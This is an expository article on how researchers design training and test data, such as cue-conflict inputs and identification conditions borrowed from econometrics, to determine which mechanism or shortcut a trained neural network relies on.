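# Designing training data to identify which mechanism a neural network uses

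## What it means to ask which mechanism a network uses

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts the weights at random values, runs the network on examples with known answers, and repeatedly shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This produces a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, but the people who ran the training do not know what the procedure is. They know that it gets the examples right, but for most tasks several different procedures would do so. Carefully designing the training and test data is one way to find out which procedure a particular network uses.

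Suppose a classifier, a network that sorts pictures into classes, is trained only on red circles (class 1), green squares (class 2) and blue triangles (class 3). After training, it sorts new pictures of this kind without a mistake. Its accuracy doesn't show whether it uses shape or colour, because both rules give the same answer on these pictures. A red triangle would show which rule it uses, because a network that uses shape would put it in class 3 and a network that uses colour would put it in class 1.

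Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, ran a fuller version of this experiment. They trained networks of three different designs, ten times each from different random starting weights, on small drawn figures whose colour, shape, size and orientation all pointed to the same one of three labels. At test they mixed the properties freely and scored each network once with colour as the right answer, once with shape, and so on. With just two properties, three colours and three shapes make nine combinations, only three of which appear in training. A network that goes purely by colour gets all nine right when colour counts as the answer, but only three when shape does. The results were close to this. All three designs scored nearly 100% for colour, and two of them scored about 33% for every other property.

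Their experiment on photographs of faces gave a less clear result. Age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label in training, and the networks tended to rely more on ethnicity, but none of the three cues explained the perfect scores on pictures like those in training. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks used another cue that nobody had labelled. Tests of this sort compare only the mechanisms that somebody thought to list, and the true one may not be on the list.

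### Shortcuts and general algorithms

Researchers usually set aside a random portion of their examples for testing and train on the rest. The test examples are new to the network but come from the training distribution, meaning the probability of each kind of example appearing in training. Blue triangles make up a third of the pictures above and red triangles none of them, so a red triangle is out of distribution. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where testing on held-out examples did not show which feature a network used. The network was trained to tell stars from moons, in pictures where stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and moons at the other two corners. It could have used shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did very well on held-out pictures, but its accuracy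 fell to chance once the researchers broke the link with position.

Position was a shortcut, meaning a procedure that gives right answers on the training distribution but fails on other inputs where the task is still well defined. A general algorithm gives right answers on every input for which the task is defined. Both definitions assume that the task is defined independently of the training data, which is not always true. The pictures of coloured shapes don't determine whether a red triangle belongs to class 1 or class 3, so neither rule is a shortcut until somebody says what the classes stand for. Arithmetic and English grammar are easier in this respect, because the right answer to an unseen sum, for example, doesn't depend on what anyone intends the network to do.

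*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has not settled on a formal definition. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that adds information about the answer beyond what the core feature provides during training, but not afterwards. Under this definition, colour is not spurious in the opening example, even if shape is the intended rule, because shape already determines the label. But the example is useful precisely because the two cues agree perfectly. The broader definition, which counts a feature as spurious if relying on it fails outside the training distribution, includes such cases.

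### Function, algorithm, implementation

Asking which mechanism a network uses can mean asking about any of three levels. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that any information-processing system can be described at these levels, and Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply them to networks. The top level is the problem the system solves, which for most experiments means its input-output function, or which answer goes with which input. The middle level is the algorithm, the steps and intermediate representations that produce the answer. The bottom level is the implementation, the particular weights and units that carry out the steps. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on AI consciousness, illustrates the middle level with two sorting algorithms that return the same sorted list by different steps. Bubble sort swaps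 neighbouring items until none are out of order, while merge sort splits the list, sorts the halves and joins them.

A behavioural test feeds in inputs and records outputs. It therefore reaches the function directly, though only on the inputs somebody tried. It reaches the algorithm when the candidate algorithms compute different functions, as the colour rule and the shape rule do. No list of numbers will ever separate bubble sort from merge sort by the sorted result, so for an experimenter who records nothing else they are observationally equivalent. (The exact conditions come in "When data can tell two mechanisms apart".)

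Recording more than whether each answer is right can help identify the mechanism. Cognitive psychologists have long inferred mental procedures from reaction times and patterns of error, and Ku and colleagues recommend doing the same for language models. In one of their examples, GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 but 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. A procedure that goes through the list adding one each time should not do so much worse on 29, so the errors are strong evidence against plain counting, though they do not show what the model does instead. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that different systems can carry out the same function in different ways, but that edge cases and patterns of breakdown can point to a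 specific algorithm, so it is a mistake to treat "behavioural" and "mechanistic" research as opposed.

Researchers must also choose how finely to describe an algorithm, and that choice can determine whether two networks count as using the same one. They disagree about this for modular addition, which is clock arithmetic, here with 59 hours on the dial. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that networks trained on the same sums learn different algorithms. Both algorithms place each number at a point on a circle. The "Clock" adds the two angles, while the "Pizza" averages the two points and works out which slice of the disc the average falls in. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that both are versions of one abstract algorithm, just as a graph search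 is the same whether the programmer stores the waiting nodes in a queue or a linked list.

So far both sides could be right, each at its own level of detail. But *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) later argued that the Clock does not arise in practice, and that the networks said to contain it have the same internal geometry as the Pizza networks. This is a disagreement about what is in the weights, so choosing a level of description won't settle it. A mechanism is the procedure by which a trained network turns inputs into outputs, described at a stated level of detail. Once that level is stated, the question of which mechanism a network uses has a right answer.

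### Where the question comes from

Animal psychologists faced this problem long before anyone trained a neural network. Geirhos and colleagues recount the case of rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze until the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint. Their 2020 article grouped similar failures under the name "shortcut learning", including a pneumonia detector that recognised which hospital an X-ray came from. They also adapted an old maxim from comparative psychology, that researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain the result equally well. This is a sensible rule about the burden of proof, but it is not evidence that a network uses a shortcut, because a network that could have relied on one may still have learned the general algorithm.

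One experimental design comes from linguistics. English speakers turn "My walrus can giggle" into "Can my walrus giggle?", and two rules would produce that question: move the main verb's auxiliary to the front (the hierarchical rule), or move whichever auxiliary comes first (the linear rule). The rules give different results for "My walrus that will eat can giggle", where the linear rule yields the ungrammatical "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?" Noam Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus is that children rarely if ever hear sentences that would decide between the rules, yet settle on the hierarchical one, so they must have an innate constraint. In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) tested this argument on networks that have no such constraint. They withheld every deciding question from training, then tested the networks on those questions.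 One of the six network designs showed a strong preference for moving the main verb's auxiliary, which is some evidence that a learner can come to prefer hierarchy without an explicit rule requiring it. It is weaker evidence about children, who do not learn from pairs of statements and questions.

A third line of work examines the network's internals. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claimed that one can read algorithms off the weights of an image classifier. Their examples were several small circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections said to produce a given behaviour. One of these circuits detects curves. To check their interpretation of it, they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work into taking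 a network apart, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace this research back to work on small networks in the 1980s, before it had its current name.

The problem of rival accounts remains when researchers look inside the network. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits that automated methods had proposed for the same behaviour of a language model. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well ranked higher on a standard score. Internal evidence, including activation patching (swapping internal values between runs), needs its own controls, which "Checking the mechanism inside the network" covers.

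### Data that push and data that reveal

Training data can push a network towards one mechanism, and test data can reveal which mechanism it has. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, use data in both ways in one experiment on the question task. They test on sentences where the linear and hierarchical rules give different answers, so a network that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%. To influence which rule the network learns, they vary the training data for a side task in which it only copies statements. Some statements have a clause between subject and verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". When the copied statements included none of this kind, all 50 training runs failed to learn the hierarchical rule. When every copied statement was of this kind, the runs strongly favoured the hierarchical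 rule.

Qin and colleagues influenced the networks through the copying side task and kept the training questions ambiguous, so that every candidate rule fit them equally well. If the researchers had included the deciding questions in training, the networks would have had to get them right, and success would have revealed little about which rule the networks favour when the data leave the choice open.

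The effect of training data on a network's mechanism can also be temporary. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, a 2026 study of image classifiers, found that networks rely less on surface texture if texture predicts the label poorly while the decision rule is forming. Later training on data full of the shortcut quickly erased this benefit. So even well-designed training data can't prove on their own which mechanism a network uses, and researchers still have to run a test on the trained network that distinguishes the possible mechanisms.

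That test should record what kind of mistake the network makes. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies robots trained with each spoken or written task always paired with the same irrelevant visual cue. At test, the researchers swap the cues between tasks and count how often the robot attempts the task that the cue used to accompany, separately from its other failures. A robot that attempts the instructed task and fails has not followed the cue, but an accuracy figure alone would count both failures the same way.

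### One network, a learner, or a spread of seeds

The starting weights and the order of the training examples are random. A number called the seed determines both, and two runs that differ only in their seed can produce networks that use different mechanisms. Statements about "the mechanism" therefore come in three kinds, which need different evidence.

A claim about one network, such as "this network moves the first auxiliary", is about a single set of trained weights. Tests on that network can support it, and results from other training runs are irrelevant. A claim about a learner is about what an architecture, an optimiser (the rule for updating weights) and any earlier training tend to produce from given data. The learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Scimeca and colleagues' finding of a preference for colour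 is a claim about learners, and it rests on repeated runs of each design.

McCoy and colleagues show how easily a researcher could mistake a fact about one trained network for a fact about its architecture. They trained 100 networks for each combination of six designs and two artificial languages, 1,200 in all. For one design, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) with attention, most runs did badly on the withheld questions, but one was nearly perfect. Someone who had trained only that network would have described it correctly but been wrong about the architecture in general.

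The remaining kind of claim is about the spread across runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained networks from 80 random seeds per setting on the question task. Three-layer networks clustered around 70% on the deciding sentences, applying neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks reached 100%, and some scored 0%. An average over the six-layer runs would describe hardly any of them, and it could make networks split between two rules look as if they each followed a mixture of both.

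The rule a network uses can depend partly on when training stops. Qin and colleagues tracked accuracy throughout training and found that every run whose accuracy held steady on the sentences that distinguish the rules finished at 100% or 0% on them. Other runs alternated between the rules while their accuracy on ordinary test sentences stayed stable.

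## When data can tell two mechanisms apart

Testing the classifier of coloured shapes on a million more pictures like its training pictures would not show whether it uses colour or shape. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, describes the same difficulty with a person and a mirror. The person and the image move together, so someone who knew nothing about optics could watch forever without learning whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both. Manski therefore separates identification, which is about what a researcher could conclude from a sample of unlimited size, from statistical inference, which is about how much less a limited sample supports.

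Economists met the identification problem early, in studying supply and demand. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, traces its discovery to Philip Wright, who noticed in 1915 that a curve that seemed to show buyers wanting more pig iron at higher prices was really a supply curve, traced out as demand shifted. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, divided the reasoning into two steps, first from the observations to the probability distribution behind them, and then from that distribution to the equations that describe how people behave. For a network, the first step goes from its answers on a test set to how it tends to answer each kind of input, and the second goes from those tendencies to its mechanism. More test items help a researcher estimate the tendencies, but whether the tendencies reveal the mechanism depends on how the experiment is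 designed.

### Candidates, observations and equivalence

A researcher needs two lists to state the problem exactly. The first contains the candidate mechanisms that the experiment should tell apart. The second contains the observations that the design allows, meaning the inputs the network will receive and what the researcher will record about its response to them. Each candidate mechanism, together with an assumption about how often the network deviates from it, gives a probability for every possible result.

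Two candidates are observationally equivalent if they give the same probabilities for every observation on the list. The design identifies the mechanism if no two candidates are observationally equivalent, because unlimited data would then rule out all but one. *A general theory of identification* (2020) gives the usual statistical version, in which different parameter values must produce different distributions of data. As Lewbel points out, the condition has to hold for every pair, since nobody knows in advance which candidate is true. A researcher can check this condition on paper before training anything.

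If the data would rule out every candidate mechanism but one, the mechanism is what Lewbel calls point identified. If the data would rule out some candidates but leave several, it is only set identified (or partially identified), and the remaining candidates form the identified set. Manski complains that social scientists long treated identification as a yes-or-no question and so ignored what they could learn from such a set. Suppose a fifth of the people in a survey refuse to give their income. If we assume nothing about their incomes, we can only place the share of the population earning over some amount within a range 20 percentage points wide. If we assume their incomes are distributed like everyone else's, we get a single number, but the survey can't test that assumption. Stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. A researcher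 who gets a single answer about a network by leaving out plausible candidates also makes the conclusion less credible.

For a claim about a learner, each training run is one observation. Unlimited data therefore means unlimited training runs, and testing a single run on a million items still gives a sample of one.

### Two cues and four rules

Suppose every input has two cues, each present (1) or absent (0). The training set contains only inputs with both cues, labeled 1, and inputs with neither, labeled 0. Four simple rules fit these data perfectly.

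| Input (cue 1, cue 2) | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This training set is ambiguous because it contains no separating input, meaning an input on which two candidates give different outputs. The four candidates are the only deterministic rules that depend on just the two cues and fit the training data. Any such rule must output 1 on 11 and 0 on 00, but it can output either 0 or 1 on each of 10 and 01, which gives four rules.

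Testing the network on the input 10 divides the candidates into two pairs. If it answers 1, the identified set is cue 1 and OR. This is enough for some purposes. Lewbel's definition allows any feature of a model to be identified, such as the sign of an effect, and under both remaining rules cue 1 on its own is enough for a 1. The test doesn't show whether cue 2 matters. Testing the network on 01 as well does, because each rule gives a different pair of answers to the two inputs.

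Knowing which rule a network follows doesn't tell us which algorithm it uses, because different algorithms can compute the same rule, as bubble sort and merge sort do. One algorithm for OR checks cue 1 and looks at cue 2 only if cue 1 is absent. Another adds up the cues and answers 1 if the total is at least 1. Both have the same truth table, so their outputs match on every input. To tell them apart, the researcher would have to observe something else, such as the network's internal values. Even then, several explanations may fit the observations, as Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks trained on similarly small logical tasks (see "Checking the mechanism inside the network").

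### Noisy answers

Networks rarely follow a simple rule without exception. Suppose that a network departs from its rule on 10% of items, and that a researcher tests it on 20 inputs of the kinds 10 and 01, where cue 1 and cue 2 always point to different answers. Seventeen of the answers match cue 1 and three match cue 2. If the network follows cue 1, the probability of this exact series of answers is 0.9¹⁷ × 0.1³. If it follows cue 2, the probability is 0.1¹⁷ × 0.9³. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the data favour cue 1 over cue 2:

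(0.9 / 0.1)¹⁷ × (0.1 / 0.9)³ = 9¹⁷ / 9³ = 9¹⁴

That is about 23 trillion to one. Each answer that matches cue 1 multiplies the ratio by nine, and each answer that matches cue 2 divides it by nine.

The evidence against AND and OR depends on how the 20 items divide between 10s and 01s. Suppose there were ten of each, and the network answered 1 on nine of the 10s and two of the 01s. Cue 1 then matches 17 answers, OR matches 11 and AND matches 9. The ratio favours cue 1 over OR by 9⁶, about half a million, and over AND by 9⁸, about 43 million. If all 20 items had been 10s, cue 1 and OR would have tied no matter how the network answered.

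The likelihood ratio of 23 trillion comes from multiplying 20 probabilities together, which is correct only if the network's slips are independent of one another. Test items often share a template, because a researcher writes one sentence and swaps the nouns, or draws one figure and changes its colours. If something about a template causes the network to slip on one item, it will probably do so on every item made from that template. In the extreme case, 17 of the items come from one template, three come from another, and the network always treats items from the same template alike. The experiment then contains only two independent observations, one for each rule, and the likelihood ratio is 1.

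The ratio is also sensitive to the assumed slip rate. If the rate is 25% instead of 10%, the ratio falls to 3¹⁴, or about 4.8 million. A researcher can estimate the rate on the inputs 11 and 00, where all four rules give the same answer, so any other answer must be a slip. But the network trained on those inputs, and it may well slip more often on unfamiliar ones.

A more serious problem arises if the true rule is not on the list. The network might use a third cue that nobody labelled, and if that cue gives the same answer as cue 1 on 17 of the 20 items, the researcher will calculate the same ratio of 9¹⁴. A poor fit sometimes reveals the problem. If only 14 of the 20 answers had matched cue 1, the ratio favouring cue 1 over cue 2 would still be 9⁸, but cue 1 would be a bad account of the network, because a network that followed it with 10% slips would score 14 or lower only about 1% of the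 time. A score of 17 would not reveal the problem, because it is close to the 18 matches expected from such a network.

### What a design needs

The candidate list has to contain the true mechanism. Otherwise, the experiment finds the least bad candidate and the researcher mistakes it for the truth. Lewbel stresses that identification always requires a model, even in a purely experimental setting, and Hendry, Lu and Mizon (2001) warn in *Model Identification and Non-unique Structure* that a correctly identified model need not correspond to the structure that produced the data. The best protection is a list that is complete by construction, like the four rules above, although those are complete only for networks that ignore everything except the two cues. The next best protection is to check absolute fit. *GPdoemd* (Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues, 2018), a paper on telling rival models of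 chemical and biological processes apart, describes a procedure that discards any model whose errors are too large for measurement noise to explain. This can leave no models, which is disappointing but far better than a confident wrong answer.

The design also has to include separating inputs, because a random sample of held-out examples may contain hardly any. If two classifiers are each 98% accurate on such a sample, they must agree on at least 96% of it, whatever their mechanisms. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) imagine a network that tells pets from wild animals by traces of the camera, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. On ordinary photographs, its answers would look much like a person's. A phone picture of a wolf would separate the two, because the network would classify the wolf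 as a pet. An input can separate candidate mechanisms only if each one makes a definite prediction about it. For example, a purple circle can't test the colour rule until we specify how a rule learned from red, green and blue treats purple.

A few separating inputs are not enough if the cues rarely vary independently, especially when the candidate mechanisms differ by degree. Suppose the network computes a score, w₁ × cue 1 + w₂ × cue 2, and the researcher wants to know the two weights. If the cues always agree, only the sum of the weights affects the score. A network that puts all its weight on cue 1 then behaves the same as one that puts it all on cue 2 or half on each.

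Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, gave a general test for this kind of failure. It uses the information matrix, which measures how sharply the probability of the data responds to small changes in the parameters. Rothenberg proved that, under mild conditions, the parameters are locally identifiable exactly when this matrix is nonsingular, which means that every small change in the parameters has some detectable effect. In the example the matrix is singular, because raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount changes nothing. Local identifiability doesn't rule out equivalent parameter values farther away. If the data depended only on the square of a weight, they could distinguish 2 from nearby values but not from −2.

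If two cues never vary independently, more data of the same kind will not show how much weight the network gives each one. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *Identification*, note that no method can consistently estimate an unidentified parameter, meaning that the estimate will not reliably approach the true value as data accumulate. If the cues disagree on one item in a hundred, the weights are identified in principle, but only about ten items in a test of 1,000 help to separate the cues' effects.

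An experiment can show that a learner prefers one cue to another only if the learner can use both, and this condition is easy to overlook. A network that classifies red triangles by their colour, for example, may never have been able to tell shapes apart. The result would still show that this network uses colour, but not that the learner prefers colour to shape. The natural check is to train the same kind of network on data where only shape predicts the label. If it can't learn shape there either, the original experiment measured an inability rather than a preference.

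The network must also be able to handle the test inputs, which are often strange. Golan and colleagues found that digit classifiers confidently recognised digits in artificial images that looked meaningless to people. One classifier trained on many images without digits made the same kind of mistake, which suggests that the problem was not only a lack of such images in training.

Changing a cue should change nothing else that the network might respond to. A triangle as wide and as tall as a circle covers less of the picture, so swapping one for the other also changes the coloured area. A network that measures coloured area could then appear to use shape. Testing it with a smaller circle would show which cue it uses, because this changes the area but not the shape.

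Golan and colleagues point out a related weakness in tests that alter a picture to fool a classifier. Testers usually assume that the right answer stays the same, but if the alteration is large, people may agree with the classifier that the picture now shows something else. Random assignment doesn't remove the need for assumptions like these. Economists have studied one of them, the exclusion restriction, in detail (see "Lessons from econometrics on what an intervention on data shows").

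### Choosing the most informative test

Once a design meets these conditions, the researcher still has to choose which inputs to test. One approach, which Olofsson and colleagues trace to Hunter and Reiner (1965), is to test where the candidates' predictions differ most, but it ignores how certain those predictions are. Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, wanted a method for research that aims to discover a mechanism rather than only predict an output. They suggested choosing the test that should reduce the researcher's uncertainty the most.

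*A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria* (Meeter, Pirie and Blot, 1968) describes a way to choose the next test. The researcher gives each candidate a probability pᵢ and measures uncertainty by the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is highest when all candidates are equally likely and zero when one is certain. The best next test is the one with the largest expected drop in entropy, which is the present entropy minus the average entropy after the test, taken over its possible results.

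In the two-cue example, the four equally likely rules have an entropy of 2 bits. Testing 11 or 00 gives no information, since all the rules agree there. Without slips, testing 10 gives 1 bit because it rules out half the rules, and testing 01 afterwards gives the other bit. With 10% slips, a single 10 item gives only 0.53 bits, so the researcher needs several.

How much an item can reveal also depends on the items already tested. After three 10 items that all get the answer 1, cue 1 and OR are the only serious candidates. A fourth 10 item would provide less than 0.01 bits of information, because these two rules agree on it, while a 01 item would still provide 0.53 bits. A researcher who kept testing 10s could build up an enormous likelihood ratio against cue 2 and learn nothing more about whether the network uses cue 1 or OR. Olofsson and colleagues discuss this problem as model lumping,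 in which some criteria favour tests that split the candidates into widely separated groups, even if the candidates within each group are almost indistinguishable.

Box and Hill maximised an upper bound on the expected drop because they found the exact value hard to calculate for their models. Meeter and colleagues thought the bound was a strange thing to maximise and noted that it can favour tests of candidates that earlier data have nearly ruled out. With a short list of rules and yes-or-no answers, the researcher can calculate the expected drop directly.

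Choosing tests this way can save a lot of data. Meeter and colleagues simulated the problem of finding one odd coin, which lands heads 45% of the time, among fair ones. With three coins, a procedure that chose which coin to toss next needed 1,518 tosses on average, and one that picked coins at random needed 2,695. With twelve coins, the averages were 6,060 and 24,206. The advantage grew with the number of candidates because, under random selection, most tosses go to coins that are already unlikely to be the odd one.

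Candidates with adjustable parameters are harder to test, because a rival can adjust to fit whatever the network does. Atkinson and Fedorov proposed a criterion for this case in 1975, called T-optimality. As Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2012), in *T-Optimal Designs for Discrimination Between Two Polynomial Models*, set it out, the researcher assumes that one model, A, is true. For any proposed set of test inputs, the researcher then adjusts the rival, B, until its predictions come as close as possible to A's, and measures the gap that is left:

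gap = the minimum, over B's settings, of Σ wᵢ (A's prediction at xᵢ − B's prediction at xᵢ)²

Here wᵢ is the share of test items placed at input xᵢ. The best design makes this remaining gap as large as possible. Dette and colleagues ran a simulation in which they used 48 noisy measurements to tell a cubic curve from a straight line. They detected the strongest curve they tried 90% of the time with a T-optimal design, compared with 64% with evenly spaced measurements.

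By this criterion, which inputs are worth testing depends on which candidate mechanisms are still being considered. Suppose one candidate is a noisy network that follows cue 1 but makes mistakes on 10% of all items. The other is a "switcher" that never makes mistakes but follows cue 1 on a randomly chosen share of items and cue 2 on the rest. If the switcher's share is fixed at one half, the inputs 10 and 01 tell the two apart, because the switcher follows cue 1 on only 50% of them. If the share is adjustable, setting it to 90% makes the switcher's answers on 10 and 01 identical to the noisy network's. Then only 11 and 00, which were useless for choosing among the four rules, can separate the two, because the noisy network gets 10% of those inputs wrong and the switcher gets none wrong.

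There are far too many possible images or texts to compare one by one. Golan and colleagues used a computer to generate informative images. They were testing neural networks as models of human vision, but the same logic applies when the network is the unknown. They took two classifiers at a time, started from an image of random noise, and repeatedly adjusted the pixels until, for example, one classifier detected a 7 but no 3, while the other detected a 3 but no 7. Whatever a person sees in the resulting "controversial" image, at least one classifier must be wrong. The search can fail, and it must fail if both classifiers draw the boundary between the digits in the same place. Golan and colleagues considered choosing images by expected drop in entropy, following Box and Hill, but judged this impractical for large networks without strong assumptions.

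They ran this on nine digit classifiers, which makes 36 pairs, and showed 30 people 720 controversial images along with 100 ordinary ones. The classifier that best predicted people's judgements was one that learns what each digit tends to look like and asks which digit would best account for the image. To check that the ranking did not depend on a lucky selection, they recalculated it many times with random resamples of both the people and the images. (In a test built from templates, the researcher should resample whole templates.)

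Golan and colleagues found that all nine digit classifiers predicted each person's answers significantly less well than other people's answers did, so the winner's rank alone is not good evidence that people recognise digits in a similar way. On the ordinary images alone, the overall winner also did worse than some of its rivals. Both results recurred in a second experiment, with seven classifiers of small photographs. A true model should have predicted people's answers about as well as other people's answers did, and should not have lost to a rival on one kind of image, so probably neither experiment included a true model of human vision. Golan and colleagues also used a single trained network to represent each kind of model, so their rankings apply only to those networks.

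## Training where two rules agree and testing where they differ

When two rules both fit the training data, the learner's inductive bias and the random seed determine which one a network learns. Researchers can therefore measure the bias by training networks on data where two rules agree and testing them on inputs where the rules differ.

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, define this design for two rules, h₁ and h₂, each of which labels any input x as 0 or 1. Every training example has the label y = h₁(x) = h₂(x). Every test example has h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x), and h₁ gives the label 1 in half of them. The network's score for h₁ is the share of test examples on which it gives the same label as h₁. Because there are only two labels, the network agrees with exactly one rule on each test example, so its scores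 for the two rules add up to 1. A network that scores 0.5 might be guessing, always answering 1, or following each rule half the time.

A low score for a rule could also mean that the learner cannot learn it, so the design needs control tasks. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019) included them in a small experiment in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*. They drew pictures 30 pixels wide in three classes, with two cues to each picture's class. One cue was a pattern of scattered dots, which spread over the whole picture or gathered in the centre or the corner. The other was a code of three small symbols, such as two ×s and a +.

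For the control tasks, Wolnitza and Dellen trained networks on pictures with only one of the cues. These networks scored 99% on new pictures with dots alone and 100% on those with symbols alone, so this kind of network could learn either cue. When the same kind of network was trained on pictures with both cues, it scored 96% when it could use only the dots and 33%, chance level for three classes, when it could use only the symbols. Wolnitza and Dellen think the networks relied on the dots because they learned them faster. Training took an average of 849 passes through the data to learn the symbols and 95 to learn the dots.

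This test has a weakness because it removes one cue instead of setting the two against each other. Removing a cue also changes the picture in other ways, such as by roughly halving the number of marked pixels. Even networks trained on dots alone, which had no reason to use symbols, fell from 99% to 79% when the test pictures also contained symbols. Wolnitza and Dellen also ran a test in which 23% of the pictures had dots from the wrong class. The networks trained on both cues scored 76%, about what a network would score if it followed the dots and ignored the symbols.

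### More than two cues

Scimeca and colleagues' experiments on drawn figures and faces extend the design to any number of cues. Imagine a grid with one axis per cue. If there are K cues with L values each, the grid has Lᴷ cells, and the training set uses only the L cells on the diagonal, where every cue points to the same label. With four cues and three values, that is three cells out of 81. The test uses the whole grid, and each cue gets a score:

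score for cue k = the average, over all cells, of the probability that the network's answer matches cue k

Scimeca and colleagues prove that a network scores 100% for a cue if and only if it always answers according to that cue, in which case it scores 1/L for every other cue.

A cue's low score in this design depends on which other cues are available. When Scimeca and colleagues stopped colour from predicting the label, the networks preferred size instead. When ethnicity no longer predicted the label in photographs of faces, the networks preferred gender. Scimeca and colleagues explain the order of preference by the length of each cue's shortest description. Rules with short descriptions take up more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to end at one of them. The researchers' estimates of description length fit the preferences they observed.

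In the photographs, no listed cue explained the networks' perfect scores on familiar pictures, so Scimeca and colleagues suspected an unlisted one. The networks may instead have combined the listed cues. Suppose a network takes a majority vote among age, gender and ethnicity, each with two values. It gets every training picture right because all three cues agree there. On the full grid, it matches any given cue unless the other two both disagree with it, which happens in a quarter of the cells, so it scores 75% for each cue.

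The eight individual cells can separate these explanations, although the average scores can't. A voting network gives the same answer to nearly every picture in a cell, while a network that uses something else, such as lighting, gives different answers within the cell. A researcher who suspects an unlisted cue should therefore look at the cells before searching for it.

### When one cue is more reliable or easier to use

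Equal-cue experiments show which cue a learner prefers, but not how unreliable that cue can become before the learner stops using it. Wolnitza and Dellen partly tested this by putting the wrong dots in 23% of the training pictures. The networks learned both cues, scoring 85% on symbols alone and 77% on dots alone.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied two properties of a cue separately. Predictivity is how often the cue indicates the right label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input. They gave every example two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature, and a class y of −1 or +1. Each number comes from a bell curve centred on y × μ, and its predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the class. With μ = 1.28, for example, the sign is right 90% of the time. The network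 never sees these numbers directly. It receives a list of 100 values,

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

where w_s and w_c are random directions. Raising α_s makes the shortcut a larger part of the input without making it any more predictive.

Both numbers carry information about the class, so some use of the shortcut is reasonable. Hermann and colleagues therefore calculated how much the best possible classifier would rely on the shortcut, and counted only the excess as bias. When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. The bias grew with the number of layers. Linear networks had little bias, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a standard image classifier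 relied too much on whichever shape was larger.

The result of an equal-cue experiment depends partly on how the researcher drew the cues. In Scimeca and colleagues' experiment, the networks might have used shape instead of colour if the coloured area had been only a few pixels wide. Their result is evidence that these networks use colour rather than shape when colour is this easy to see, but not that networks do so in general.

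Availability also depends on the learner. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) showed this with parity cues, which depend on whether the number of 1s in certain positions of a string is odd or even. The network has to learn which positions count. Longer strings make the cue less available, and random errors make it less predictive. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, handled errors better than simpler fully connected networks but struggled more with long strings. The Transformers also had about 35 times as many weights and different training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

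*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* examines in detail what happens as a shortcut becomes more reliable. One experiment used photographs of ten kinds of object, each with one of ten textures laid faintly over it. The researchers trained only a final classifier on top of several existing sets of image features, which they kept fixed. They varied how often the texture matched the object during training, then tested on pictures where it matched equally often and on pictures where texture and object always conflicted.

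| Training pictures with matching texture | Accuracy on pictures like those in training | Accuracy on conflicting pictures | Conflicting pictures classified by texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 57% | 5% |
| 25% | 72% | 55% | 10% |
| 50% | 84% | 51% | 18% |
| 75% | 91% | 45% | 29% |
| 100% | 100% | 11% | 86% |

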